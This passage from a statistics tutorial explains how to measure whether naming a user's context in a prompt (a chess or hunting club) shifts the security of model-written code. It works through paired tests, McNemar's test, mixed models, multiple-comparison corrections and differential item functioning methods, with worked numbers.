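That is true only if the working programs come from comparable tasks. Suppose there are 100 easy tasks, on which 10% of working programs are vulnerable, and 100 hard tasks, on which 40% are. A strong model that solves all 200 has a vulnerability rate of 25%. A weak model that solves only the easy ones has a rate of 10%, although both models have the same rate on the easy tasks.

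Keeping the broken programs creates the opposite problem. The strong model produces working, secure code on 75% of tasks and the weak one on 45%, although their code is equally secure on the tasks that both can do. Ren recommends never reporting the rate of secure code among working programs without at least giving the share of programs that work.

Both problems can arise when one model writes code for two clubs, if one club's name makes the model fail more often on hard tasks. They also affect studies of prompt wording. Wang and colleagues excluded broken programs when they compared clear and vague prompts, to avoid confusing ordinary failures with security flaws. But if vague prompts led to more failures, the remaining programs written from those prompts may have come from easier tasks.

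### Comparing only the tasks that worked in both contexts

One remedy is to compare the clubs only on tasks where both have results, as Wu and colleagues do for their six models. Over all 450 tasks, GLM-5.3 wrote working, secure code for 21.3% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 18.0%. On the 271 tasks where all six models wrote working code, the figures were 25.1% and 24.7%, so GLM's lead came almost entirely from writing working code more often.

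They also gave each model the same vulnerability in tasks of different sizes, from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of a project. The share of DeepSeek's programs that both worked and were secure fell from 22.7% on the smallest tasks to 16.0% on the largest. On the 75 vulnerabilities where its code worked at every size, 24.0% of its programs were secure on the smallest tasks and 26.7% on the largest, a difference of only two programs. Its code failed more often on larger tasks, but there is no sign that its working code was less secure.

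A comparison that leaves out programs that fail their tests applies only to the remaining tasks, which are probably easier than the rest. If mentioning the hunting club makes the model's code worse, especially for difficult upload forms, and those programs also tend to fail their tests, the effect won't show up in this comparison.

Refusals also complicate the comparison when the model answers a task only some of the time. Suppose it writes all ten upload forms for the chess club but only five of ten for the hunting club. Comparing the ten with the five is fair only if, within a task, refusing is unrelated to how secure the program would have been. This assumption could easily be false, because a model that reasons before answering might refuse whenever it notices a danger in the request, and those might be the runs in which it would have written the most careful code. To avoid the assumption,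 the researcher can keep only tasks that the model always answered for both clubs, or calculate bounds for the others.

### Cut-off answers and retries

A limit on output length can remove programs, just as a refusal can. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested 32 models on a benchmark that originally allowed 2,048 tokens per answer. That limit was too low for models that reason before answering, so they raised it to 65,536 for most of them. If the hunting-club prompt makes a model reason for longer, a tight limit will cut off more of its programs, particularly on hard tasks. The researcher should set the limit high enough that answers rarely reach it, and record when they do.

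Agents also have limits on steps and cost. Between 5% and 11% of the agent runs in Yu and colleagues' study reached one of these limits, but excluding those runs changed the rate of secure code by at most 0.7 points. This check is worth repeating for each club, because a small change in the overall rate could hide a difference between clubs.

Retries can hide the problem completely. If a script repeats every refused request until the model writes a program, the researcher gets 2,000 programs for each club with no visible gaps, but the hunting-club programs still come only from runs in which the model agreed to answer. Yu and colleagues repeat a run only when the testing equipment fails, never because of what the model wrote. Real users often try again, so a researcher may want to study retries. They can still record the first answer and use it for the main comparison.

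## Estimating the average shift from matched pairs

The researcher can estimate the average shift once every request has an outcome, even if that outcome is a refusal. The estimate is easiest with one program per task and context, scored as a success or a failure.

### One program per task

The table compares a neutral prompt with a prompt that describes the user, on 1,055 programming problems. The counts come from the user-identity experiment by Gupta and colleagues.

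| | Solved with description | Failed with description | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with neutral prompt | 635 | 78 | 713 |
| Failed with neutral prompt | 40 | 302 | 342 |
| Total | 675 | 380 | 1,055 |

The success rate fell from 67.6% to 64.0%, or 3.6 points. On 937 problems the result was the same with both prompts, so these problems don't show which prompt works better. The other 118 are *discordant pairs*, which the model solved with only one of the prompts. If the description makes no difference, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, so we would expect about 59 in each direction, with a standard deviation of about 5.4. The actual split was 78 to 40, which is surprising under that assumption.

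*McNemar's test* measures how surprising the gap between the two discordant counts would be if it were due to chance alone. The statistic is the squared difference between the counts divided by their sum, which is (78 − 40)² / (78 + 40) = 12.2. Gupta and colleagues used a version with a *continuity correction*, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. The corrected statistic is 37² / 118 = 11.6, with a p-value of about 0.0007, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 10,000.

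The correction generally isn't a good idea. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with no true difference and at most 100 pairs. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm about 5% of the time. On average, the corrected version gave one only 1.9% of the time, and the uncorrected version 4.3%. Because the corrected version is so cautious, it also misses more real differences. They recommend either the uncorrected test or the *mid-p* test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities exactly but counts only half the probability of the observed result.

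The choice of test can matter in close cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two models whose scores differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The uncorrected test gave a p-value of 0.049, and the exact test gave 0.054.

The standard error of the 3.6-point gap is about 1.0 point when we pair the results by problem. If we treated the two columns of results as separate samples, it would be about 2.1 points, and the p-value would rise to about 0.08.

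However, we can't conclude that the description broke 78 problems and fixed 40. If the model solves a problem half the time, two runs with identical prompts will have different outcomes half the time. With only one program per prompt, we can't tell which discordant pairs are due to the description.

### What an odds ratio of 0.51 means

Dividing 40 by 78 gives an odds ratio of 0.51. Suppose the model solves a particular problem with probability p under the neutral prompt and q with the description. The chance of solving it only with the description is q(1 − p), and the chance of solving it only with the neutral prompt is p(1 − q). Dividing the first chance by the second gives the odds of success with the description divided by the odds with the neutral prompt. If this ratio is the same for every problem, 40/78 estimates it, even if some problems are much harder than others.

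So the description would roughly halve the odds of solving any given problem. A success rate of 50% would fall to 34%, and one of 95% would fall to 91%.

The model solved 64.0% of the problems with this description, which is 95% of the 67.6% it solved with the neutral prompt, so an odds ratio of 0.51 doesn't mean that it solved half as many. Gupta and colleagues write that the outputs are about "half as likely to succeed as to fail", relative to the neutral prompt, but the model solved 675 problems with this description and failed 380. The odds ratio calculated from the overall solve rates is 0.85, which differs from 0.51 because it describes the whole set of problems instead of a single one.

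### Several programs per task

With ten programs per prompt, each task has a vulnerability rate for each club. If 1 of 10 login pages is vulnerable for the chess club and 3 of 10 for the hunting club, the difference for that task is +20 percentage points. If 4 of 10 gallery pages are vulnerable for the chess club and 3 of 10 for the hunting club, the difference is −10 points. The average shift is the mean of the 200 differences, which is 4 points in the running example.

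The uncertainty comes from how much the differences vary from task to task. Suppose their variance is 0.026, which is a standard deviation of about 16 points. Then:

standard error = √(variance of the differences / number of tasks) = √(0.026 / 200) = 1.14 points

The gap divided by its standard error, known as z, is about 3.5, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 6.2 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for comparing one model in two contexts.

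A common shortcut treats all 4,000 programs as independent, which gives a standard error of 1.31 points and a z of about 3.1. That standard error is too large here because it counts differences in difficulty between tasks as noise, even though both clubs had the same tasks.

It can also be too optimistic. The variance of the task differences has two parts:

variance of the differences = sampling randomness / programs per prompt + variance of the true shifts

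The shortcut leaves out the second part, the variance from uneven shifts. If every task starts at 20% and only the 20 upload tasks get worse, rising to 60%, the average shift is still 4 points. But the variance is now about 0.033 from sampling plus 0.014 from the uneven shifts, so the correct standard error is 1.54 points, compared with 1.31 from the shortcut. The shortcut becomes more misleading as more programs are generated. With 100 programs per prompt, the correct standard error falls only to 0.94 points, while the shortcut gives 0.41.

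These figures treat the 200 tasks as a sample from a larger set of possible tasks. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions, from *prediction noise*, which comes from the model's varying answers. A company that builds only these 200 pages can ignore data noise, and its standard error in the upload example would be 1.28 points. Most researchers want to draw conclusions about other tasks too, so they need to include both kinds of noise.

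Wang shows that for two typical models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference from about 6 points to 4. It falls to 1 or 2 when the researcher also averages over many answers per problem.

### Related tasks

The tasks may also resemble each other. If the 200 tasks form 40 families of five, such as five versions of a login page, then a context that affects one version will probably affect the others. The researcher can average the differences within each family and treat the 40 averages as the data. If the differences within a family have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises from 1.14 to about 1.69 points, and z falls to 2.4.

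This is a simple form of *clustered standard error*, which allows for similarity within groups. Miller calculated it for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The clustered standard error of a model's score was 1.34 points, three times the 0.44 points found by treating the questions as independent.

A *bootstrap* gives much the same answer with less algebra. The computer draws 40 families at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average shift. It does this several thousand times, and the spread of the results estimates the standard error. It has to draw whole families, with all their programs, because the tasks within a family are not independent.

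### The mixed logistic model

Experiments with several wordings and several models need a statistical model that handles everything together. A mixed logistic model for the clubs could be:

logit P(vulnerable) = baseline + effect of the model + effect of hunting + extra effect of hunting for the model + effect of the task + task's own response to hunting + effect of the wording

This version predicts vulnerability, so a positive effect of hunting means worse code. The effects of hunting and of each language model are fixed, and the task and wording terms are random. In the notation of lme4, a widely used statistics package, the formula is:

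`vulnerable ~ hunting * model + (1 + hunting | task) + (1 | wording)`

The mixed model adds little when there are two contexts, one language model, one wording and complete data. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a linear version of the model gives the same test as the paired differences when there are only two conditions. The mixed model becomes useful when there are more contexts or wordings, or when refusals leave unequal numbers of programs per task, although it can't remove the bias that refusals may cause. It also estimates how much tasks vary. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends such models for AI benchmarks partly because they estimate each item's difficulty.

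The drawback is that leaving out a term can make the estimate less precise without an obvious sign of a mistake. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a model with a term for each question's subject but none for the question itself. The standard error was 1.57 points, about what an unpaired analysis would give. Adding the question term reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from paired differences.

Leaving out each task's own response to the context tends to cause the opposite error, an interval that is too narrow. Andročec fitted a logistic mixed model that gave each application specification its own baseline but not its own response to the security instructions. The odds ratio for a finding being severe was 1.71, with an interval from 1.53 to 1.91. A simpler model with clustered errors gave almost the same estimate but an interval from 1.23 to 2.40, and Andročec relied on the wider one. The fitting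 method may also have narrowed the mixed model's interval. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which compares models' behaviour on matched prompts, also got a narrower interval from its mixed model and partly attributes this to an approximation used in fitting. The paired calculation is therefore a useful check even when the mixed model is the main analysis.

A small pilot can show which terms matter. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score on a safety benchmark, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. In two of his applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small because they left out this kind of variance. A judge that is equally strict with both clubs won't bias the gap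 much, so the pilot should look for judges and wordings whose effects differ between the clubs.

### Counting findings

Some scorers return a count, such as the number of alerts per program. The paired calculation still works for counts. It subtracts each task's average count for one club from its average for the other, then averages the differences over tasks. But a few extreme programs can greatly change the result. If one of the 2,000 hunting-club programs has 200 alerts, that program alone raises the hunting-club average by 0.1.

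Researchers often prefer to report a ratio of counts. The simplest model for this is the *Poisson* model, which assumes that the variance of the counts equals their average. Alert counts usually vary more than that, because a program that repeats one bad coding pattern triggers the same alert many times. The *negative binomial* model allows for the extra variance.

Andročec used this method for the number of findings per application, with standard errors clustered by specification. Applications written with the security instructions had 0.65 times as many findings as those written without them, with an interval from 0.60 to 0.71. A Poisson mixed model gave the same ratio but a narrower interval, from 0.63 to 0.68. The Poisson assumption that the variance equals the mean was doubtful, because one group of applications had a mean of 20.15 findings and a variance of about 35.

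The researcher also has to choose a denominator. In a subset of Andročec's applications, the security instructions raised serious warnings about outside packages from 2.19 to 3.93 per application but lowered them from 0.49 to 0.40 per declared package, because the applications declared more packages. Reporting both rates lets the reader see what changed.

### The same result in different measures

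The choice of measure can make the gap between the clubs sound small or large:

| Measure | Calculation | How it sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 24% − 20% | The vulnerability rate rises by 4 points |
| Relative change in vulnerable programs | 24 / 20 = 1.20 | Hunters get 20% more vulnerable programs |
| Relative change in secure programs | 76 / 80 = 0.95 | Hunters get 5% fewer secure programs |
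| Overall odds ratio | (24/76) / (20/80) = 1.26 | The odds of a vulnerability rise by 26% |
| Extra vulnerable programs | 1 / 0.04 = 25 | One more vulnerable program in every 25 |

Percentage points are the best main measure for most readers, because they translate directly into numbers of programs. A relative change alone can mislead when the outcome is rare. If the vulnerability rate rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, it would have doubled, but only one more program in a thousand would be vulnerable. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for medical researchers, recommends reporting both measures for this reason. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8% to 20% of trials reported both.

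Even when the odds ratio is the same for every task, the ratio calculated from the average rates can be different. Suppose 160 tasks have a vulnerability rate of 2% for the chess club and the other 40 have a rate of 92%, which averages 20%. If the hunting club triples the odds on every task, the rates rise to about 6% and 97%, and the average rises to 24%. The odds ratio is 3 for each task but only about 1.3 overall, and both figures are correct. *Making apples from oranges*, a paper on medical statistics, explains that this happens even in a perfect randomised trial of any size. A mixed logistic model estimates the ratio within tasks, so a reader who compares it with an overall ratio from another study may wrongly conclude that the two disagree. The researcher can avoid this by using the fitted model to predict the vulnerability rate for each club, averaged over tasks, and reporting the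 difference in percentage points.

### Testing many contexts and outcomes

A study of one club and one outcome has a 5% chance of a false alarm at the usual threshold. A study that compares 20 hobbies with chess on four outcomes makes 80 comparisons, so it would produce about four false alarms even if no hobby had any effect.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Gupta and colleagues compared 18 user descriptions with the neutral prompt, so their significance threshold for correctness was 0.05 / 18, or about 0.0028. Eight descriptions had p-values below 0.05, but only the one with 78 and 40 discordant pairs had a p-value below the corrected threshold.

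*Holm's method* is slightly less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 18, the next with 0.05 / 17, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant, which suits a broad search for contexts worth a closer look.

The correction for multiple comparisons should cover every comparison the researcher made, including any left out of the report. Chandrahas (2026) illustrates this in *evalci*, a software package for such tests, with a ranking of nine models. The ranking involves 36 pairwise comparisons, eight of them between neighbours. After correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbours were no longer significant.

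Comparisons that share a baseline are also not independent. If the chess-club programs happen to turn out unusually well, all 20 hobbies will look bad by comparison. Extra programs for the shared baseline are therefore worth generating.

### Why the largest estimate is too large

Even after the p-values are corrected, the estimated harm from the worst-looking hobby tends to be too large, because that hobby looks worst partly by chance. Suppose again that none of the 20 hobbies has any effect, and each comparison with chess has a standard error of 1.14 points. If the chess programs contribute half of the error variance, the worst-looking hobby will appear about 1.5 points worse than chess on average.

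This is the *winner's curse*. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that the leading scores on 14 benchmarks were 0.09 to 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified the excess was 0.9 points, more than the typical margin by which a new model took the lead in 2025.

The correction uses a version of the bootstrap. It repeatedly draws a smaller set of tasks, picks the model that scores highest on them, and subtracts that model's score on all the tasks from its score on the smaller set. The average difference, rescaled for the smaller number of tasks, estimates how much the winner's score is inflated. In a check that used half the tasks to pick the winner and the other half to measure its score, the correction reduced the average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

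A researcher who can generate more programs could more simply use 100 tasks to find the worst hobby and the other 100 to estimate its effect. New programs for the same tasks would also help, but they would remove only the luck in which programs were sampled, not the luck in which tasks were included.

### Registering the main comparison

The researcher can avoid much of this problem by choosing one main comparison before generating any programs. Medical journals expect this. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a checklist for reports of randomised trials, includes items on where the trial was registered and where to find the analysis plan.

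The same discipline matters for language models because analysts have so many settings to choose from. Messing cites a study in which a dishonest analyst could have reversed the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects by choosing a convenient model and prompt.

For the clubs, the plan could define the main outcome as the share of requests that produce a working, secure program, with refusals counted as failures. The main comparison would be between ten hunting phrases and ten board-game phrases, paired by task, with every task weighted equally. The plan should also name the model version, scorer, number of programs, test and threshold. Running the analysis code on invented data first will reveal most of the decisions missing from the plan.

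The researcher can still explore everything else, as long as the report labels it as exploratory. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrects for multiple tests across its primary analyses and reports the others separately as exploratory. If the hunting club makes no difference but the fishing club appears to, the fishing result is a good reason to run a new experiment with its own registered comparison.

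## Finding which tasks shift: tests for differential item functioning

A developer can't tell from the average shift what to fix. If naming the hunting club in the prompt raises the vulnerability rate by 4 points on every task, the remedy has to cover all the code, such as removing the customer's name from the prompts or switching to another model. If it raises the rate by 40 points on the 20 upload tasks and has no effect on the others, carefully reviewing those 20 pages would be enough.

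Overall scores often hide patterns of this kind. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions. Two models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy was better at putting adjectives in order and Smaug was better at logic puzzles about three objects. Another two models got 109 and 113 out of 250 on questions about humorous names, but one scored about 30 points higher than the other when the correct option was A and about 35 points lower when it was C.

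### Checking whether the shifts vary at all

Ten programs per prompt are too few to judge whether a single task shifts. If 2 of 10 upload forms written for the chess club are vulnerable and 6 of 10 written for the hunting club are, an exact test gives a p-value of 0.17, before any correction for testing 200 tasks.

The researcher can still check whether the 200 shifts differ from each other. If the context affected every task equally, the observed shifts would vary only through sampling randomness, with a variance of about 0.033. When the context harms only the upload tasks, the observed variance is about 0.047, or 1.4 times as large. With 200 tasks, chance alone usually keeps this ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, so the researcher can conclude that the context affects some tasks more than others, but can't tell which ones.

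Grouping tasks by feature makes it easier to find the ones that shift. The 20 upload tasks together provide 200 programs per club, and 40 of the chess club's programs are vulnerable, compared with 120 of the hunting club's. That difference is clear without a sophisticated test. It is therefore worth writing a short list of task features, such as uploads, passwords and database queries, before the experiment.

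Tests for differential item functioning (DIF) can examine tasks one at a time because they use many respondents, which for code are language models.

### The Mantel–Haenszel test

Mantel and Haenszel devised this test in 1959 for medical research, and Holland and Thayer applied it to exam questions in 1988. It requires three facts about each respondent: their group, their exam score, and whether they answered the question being studied correctly.

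Suppose 120 models each write one program per task for each club, and the researcher wants to study the photo upload form. Each model counts as one respondent when it writes for chess players and as another when it writes for hunters. The researcher sorts these 240 respondents by how many secure programs they wrote for the other 199 tasks in the same context, and then counts the secure upload forms:

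| Secure programs on other tasks | Chess, secure (A) | Chess, vulnerable (B) | Hunting, secure (C) | Hunting, vulnerable (D) | A × D / N | B × C / N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 140 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 40 | 4.57 | 1.71 |
| 140 to 169 | 35 | 15 | 23 | 27 | 9.45 | 3.45 |
| 170 or more | 45 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 3.21 | 1.07 |
| Total | 88 | 32 | 48 | 72 | 17.24 | 6.24 |

N is the number of respondents in the row. The *common odds ratio* combines the rows:

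common odds ratio = sum of (A × D / N) / sum of (B × C / N) = 17.24 / 6.24 = 2.76

Among respondents with similar scores on the other tasks, the odds of a secure upload form are 2.76 times as high for the chess club as for the hunters. So a model that succeeds 80% of the time for chess players would succeed about 59% of the time for hunters.

Without the sorting, the odds ratio would be (88 × 72) / (32 × 48), or 4.1. This is higher than 2.76 because the hunting club also makes the models' other code worse in this example, which puts more hunting respondents in the lowest row. Matching on the score removes much of this shared decline, but some can remain, partly because each row covers a range of scores. So 2.76 is only an estimate of the extra harm to the upload form.

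To test whether the extra harm could be due to chance, the researcher calculates how many secure chess-club forms to expect if the club made no difference within each row. The expected number is 77, with a variance of 10.7, and the actual number is 88. The test statistic is (88 − 77)² / 10.7 = 11.3, with a p-value of about 0.0008. The original test also subtracts 0.5 from the difference before squaring, which makes it more cautious.

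### Is the shift large?

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test publisher, converts the odds ratio to a *delta scale*:

delta = −2.35 × ln(common odds ratio)

For the upload form, delta is −2.39, and the minus sign means that the task is harder in the hunting context. ETS sorts questions into three classes using the absolute value of delta. Class A (negligible) contains questions with a value below 1 or not significantly different from zero. The upload form falls in class C (large), which contains those with a value of at least 1.5 that is also significantly greater than 1. Class B (moderate) contains the rest.

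These boundaries suit exam questions better than code. A delta of 1 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.53, which would lower a success rate of 80% to about 72%. If the hunting club lowered the rate from 80% to 76% on every task, a comparison that included the average shift would give each task a delta of −0.55. That counts as negligible, although the hunters would receive 80 more vulnerable programs. A fall from 80% to 40% on the upload tasks would give a delta of −4.2. A researcher studying code should choose a size that matters in practice instead of borrowing these classes. Wallin and Huang similarly warn against applying one DIF method's size thresholds to another without checking them.

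### McNemar's test is a special case

The researcher can make the rows as narrow as they like. In the narrowest version, each row contains a single matched pair, with one program for each club. N is then 2. If both programs are secure, or both are vulnerable, A × D and B × C are both zero and the row adds nothing. If only the chess-club program is secure, the row adds 1/2 to the top of the common odds ratio. If only the hunting-club program is secure, it adds 1/2 to the bottom. With b pairs of the first type and c of the second:

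common odds ratio = (b / 2) / (c / 2) = b / c

The test statistic simplifies as well. In each of these b + c pairs, the expected number of secure chess-club programs is 1/2 and the variance is 1/4, so the statistic becomes:

(b − (b + c) / 2)² / ((b + c) / 4) = (b − c)² / (b + c)

This is McNemar's statistic without the continuity correction. It gives the same 12.2 as before for the 78 and 40 discordant pairs in the user-identity experiment. The odds ratio is 78/40, or 1.95, which is the reciprocal of the earlier 0.51.

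The matched-prompt analysis and the search for DIF therefore use the same arithmetic. They answer different questions because they hold different things constant:

| Programs in the analysis | Held constant in each row | What the odds ratio measures |
|---|---|---|
| One model, all tasks | The task | The average shift |
| One task, many models | The model | The total change on that task |
| One task, many models | The score on other tasks in the same context | Roughly the task-specific shift |

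For code, it is usually better to study a task by holding the model constant. The researcher can then see how much worse the upload form gets and compare that change with the changes on other tasks.

### Shifts that depend on ability

The common odds ratio is an average over the rows, so effects in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the hunting-club context makes weak models more likely to omit the file check but strong models less likely to. The Mantel–Haenszel test might then detect neither effect. A shift that depends on ability is called *non-uniform DIF*.

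Swaminathan and Rogers proposed logistic regression for this problem in 1990:

logit P(secure) = b0 + b1 × score + b2 × context + b3 × score × context

The context is 0 for chess and 1 for hunting. The score is again based on the other tasks, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The coefficient b2 measures the shift at an average score, and b3 measures how the shift changes as the score rises. If b2 is −1.0 and b3 is 0.5, the hunting club lowers the logit by 1.5 for a respondent one standard deviation below the average and by 0.5 for a respondent one standard deviation above it. The researcher tests the two coefficients by checking how much each improves the fit.

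This method assumes that the logit changes linearly with the score. Like the Mantel–Haenszel test, it also relies on the score, which measures ability imprecisely and may include other tasks that the context affects.

### Fitting ability directly, and testing tasks in bundles

*Item response theory* estimates the respondents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, using equations like the one with average and task-specific shifts. For a likelihood-ratio test, the researcher fits such an equation twice. One version requires the upload form to have the same difficulty in both contexts, and the other lets it differ. In both, the anchor tasks stay equal across contexts. The statistic is:

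G² = 2 × (log-likelihood with separate difficulties − log-likelihood with equal difficulties)

If the two log-likelihoods are −4,205.2 and −4,210.0, G² is 9.6. This exceeds 3.84, the 5% threshold for one extra difficulty value, so the shift is significant. Letting the loading differ too would test for non-uniform DIF.

The result depends on the equation and the anchors being right, and the method needs many respondents. *Checking Equity* cites a recommendation of 500 per group for a version that estimates three values per question, and few researchers could test 500 language models. The paper's own analysis had only 246 men, and the analysts had to drop one difficult question to get a good fit.

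*SIBTEST*, which Shealy and Stout introduced in 1993, reports a difference in success rates instead of an odds ratio:

SIBTEST effect = weighted average over score levels of (chess success rate − hunting success rate)

The differences in the three rows of the upload table are 20, 24 and 15 points, which average about 20 points when weighted by the number of respondents. SIBTEST also adjusts the success rates for luck in the scores before comparing them. If hunting respondents do worse in general, one with a high score has probably been luckier than a chess respondent with the same score.

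SIBTEST can also test a *bundle* of items together. For example, the researcher could count each respondent's secure programs across all 20 upload tasks and match respondents on the other 180. Testing bundles is especially useful for code because a shift is likely to affect several tasks of the same kind. The matching score must still exclude affected tasks.

### Finding anchors

*Purification* tries to keep tasks that show DIF out of the matching score. The researcher first calculates scores from all the tasks and tests each task for DIF, then recalculates the scores without the flagged tasks and tests every task again. This repeats until the list of flagged tasks stops changing. In the upload example, this should leave the 180 unaffected tasks as anchors.

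The procedure can also flag the wrong tasks. If mentioning the hunting club lowered code quality equally on 120 of the 200 tasks, those 120 would look normal because they are the majority, and the 80 unaffected tasks would appear to have improved. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* warns that when several items have DIF, they can also hide each other and make unaffected items look affected. The p-values are also unreliable because the researcher uses the same data to choose the anchors and test the tasks.

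A shorter list of anchors is less likely to include an affected task, but it links the two contexts less precisely.

Another approach needs no list of anchors. Among sets of shifts that fit the data equally well, the analyst can choose the one with the smallest total, ignoring signs. Wallin and Huang give an example of five questions with true shifts of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 logits. An analyst who wrongly uses the fifth question as the anchor gets −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, which fit equally well. Ignoring signs, the true shifts add up to 1.4 and the wrong ones to 2.6. Here, finding the smallest total amounts to subtracting the median shift from all five.

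*DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* uses this smallest-total rule to calculate confidence intervals and p-values for each item, without treating anchors chosen from the data as if they had been known in advance. The rule still requires that enough items have no DIF, because if 120 tasks fall by the same amount, the median falls with them.

An evaluator who assigns the contexts can avoid much of this difficulty by reporting the total change on each task, which requires no anchors. The median change then usefully describes the typical task, even if it doesn't correctly separate average shifts from task-specific ones.

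### Many contexts at once

Comparing 20 hobbies with chess on 200 tasks takes 4,000 tests. The researcher can control false alarms with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which *Checking Equity* recommends for DIF, or use versions of the Mantel–Haenszel test or logistic regression that compare all the contexts on a task together.

International school tests often use a different measure, the *root mean square deviation*. Analysts first fit one set of question difficulties to all countries. For each country and question, they measure how far the actual success rates are from the predicted ones. Chen Kaptur and Zhang (2024), in *Evaluating Four Methods for Detecting Differential Item Functioning in Large-Scale Assessments*, compared this measure with three other methods on simulated data for up to 15 groups. The measure had the best false-alarm rates when they calculated the cut-off for each situation,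 but the common fixed cut-off of 0.1 was too cautious. Ouyang and colleagues note that PISA lowered its cut-off from 0.3 in 2015 to 0.12 in 2022 without clearly explaining why.

*Random item effects* are useful when the contexts combine several attributes, such as the hobby and the country. For the clubs, the statistical model could be:

difficulty of a task in a context = usual difficulty + effect of the hobby on the task + effect of the country on the task + leftover shift

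The statistical model treats the leftover shifts as random, with a separate variance for each task. A large variance means results on that task depend on particular combinations, such as American hunters, beyond the separate effects of hobby and country. The statistical model also pulls uncertain estimates towards the values expected from the main effects, so a few programs that happen to be bad can't produce a dramatic result.

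This can pull estimates too far toward the average when a few tasks have large shifts. In the upload example with two clubs, true shifts account for about 30% of the variance in the observed differences. A basic random-effects model would keep only that share of each task's distance from the average. An upload task with an observed rise of 40 points would get an estimate of about 15 points (4 + 0.3 × 36). The estimate is poor because the model assumes a bell-shaped spread of shifts, but 20 tasks changed a lot and 180 didn't change. Adding a variable that marks which tasks handle uploads would solve this.

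*Penalised estimation* instead starts from the idea that most shifts are exactly zero. The most common version, the *lasso*, chooses the values that maximise:

log-likelihood − penalty × sum of the sizes of the task-specific shifts

A larger lasso penalty sets more shifts to zero, and the items whose shifts remain are the ones that may function differently. *Statistical inference for the penalized EM algorithm to test differential item functioning* (2023) points out that the lasso selects the right items only under certain conditions. The lasso also underestimates the size of the remaining shifts, and valid p-values for them are hard to calculate.

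With many contexts, the penalty can treat all the shifts of one task as a group. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems* introduces such a penalty, the Group Exponential Lasso, which in simulations found small shifts in particular groups that the ordinary lasso missed. If an upload form got much worse for hunters and anglers, such a method would more readily flag a small shift for target shooters on the same task.

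### What DIF tests have found in language models

The PrismEval method in the same dissertation comes closest to the club experiment because it treats prompts as the groups. It uses the responses of five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to 6,005 prompt configurations, which differ in details like the order and format of the answer options. PrismEval estimates a main effect for each prompt variable and random effects for the items. The models' scores depended strongly on the prompt, and some models were more sensitive than others. But only a small set of tasks had unusual difficulty shifts, which the dissertation attributes to ambiguity in the tasks.

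If the same is true of code, vague tasks deserve the most attention, since the model has to guess more of the requirements. Five models are too few to show how common this pattern is. Reordering answer options is also quite different from naming a customer in a prompt.

Translation produced many more shifts. Dhar and colleagues gave 102 models the 250 maths problems from MGSM in 11 languages. They also gave 103 models 400 questions from Global MMLU, a general knowledge test, in seven languages. Their anchors were the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. On average, 48.3% of the other maths problems and 31.8% of the other knowledge questions became significantly harder or easier than in English. The share reached 69% for knowledge questions in Swahili.

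The shifts averaged 1.14 logits in size in maths and 1.50 in general knowledge. Over both tests, this corresponds to about 22 percentage points for a question that a model would otherwise get right half the time. These averages ignore the direction of each shift, so random error makes them larger. The researchers also chose the anchors from the same data. Even so, shifts this common are hard to explain as errors. Replacing one word in a coding prompt should have less effect than translating every word, so these numbers are a poor estimate of the shifts to expect from the clubs.

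Matching models on a total score can create apparent DIF when the score combines different abilities. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used 398 prompts from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models that had similar overall refusal scores. To set a strict threshold, they simulated 5,000 sets of results without DIF and recorded the largest test statistic in each. The Mantel–Haenszel test flagged 13 prompts. When they matched the models separately on their scores for direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios, and copyright requests, the test flagged only one.

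A single score for secure coding could cause the same problem if one company's models were good at database security and another's at file uploads. Stewart and colleagues caution that the narrower scores may also have absorbed real differences between the developers. In the club experiment, the same models write for both clubs, so differences between companies can't create a gap.

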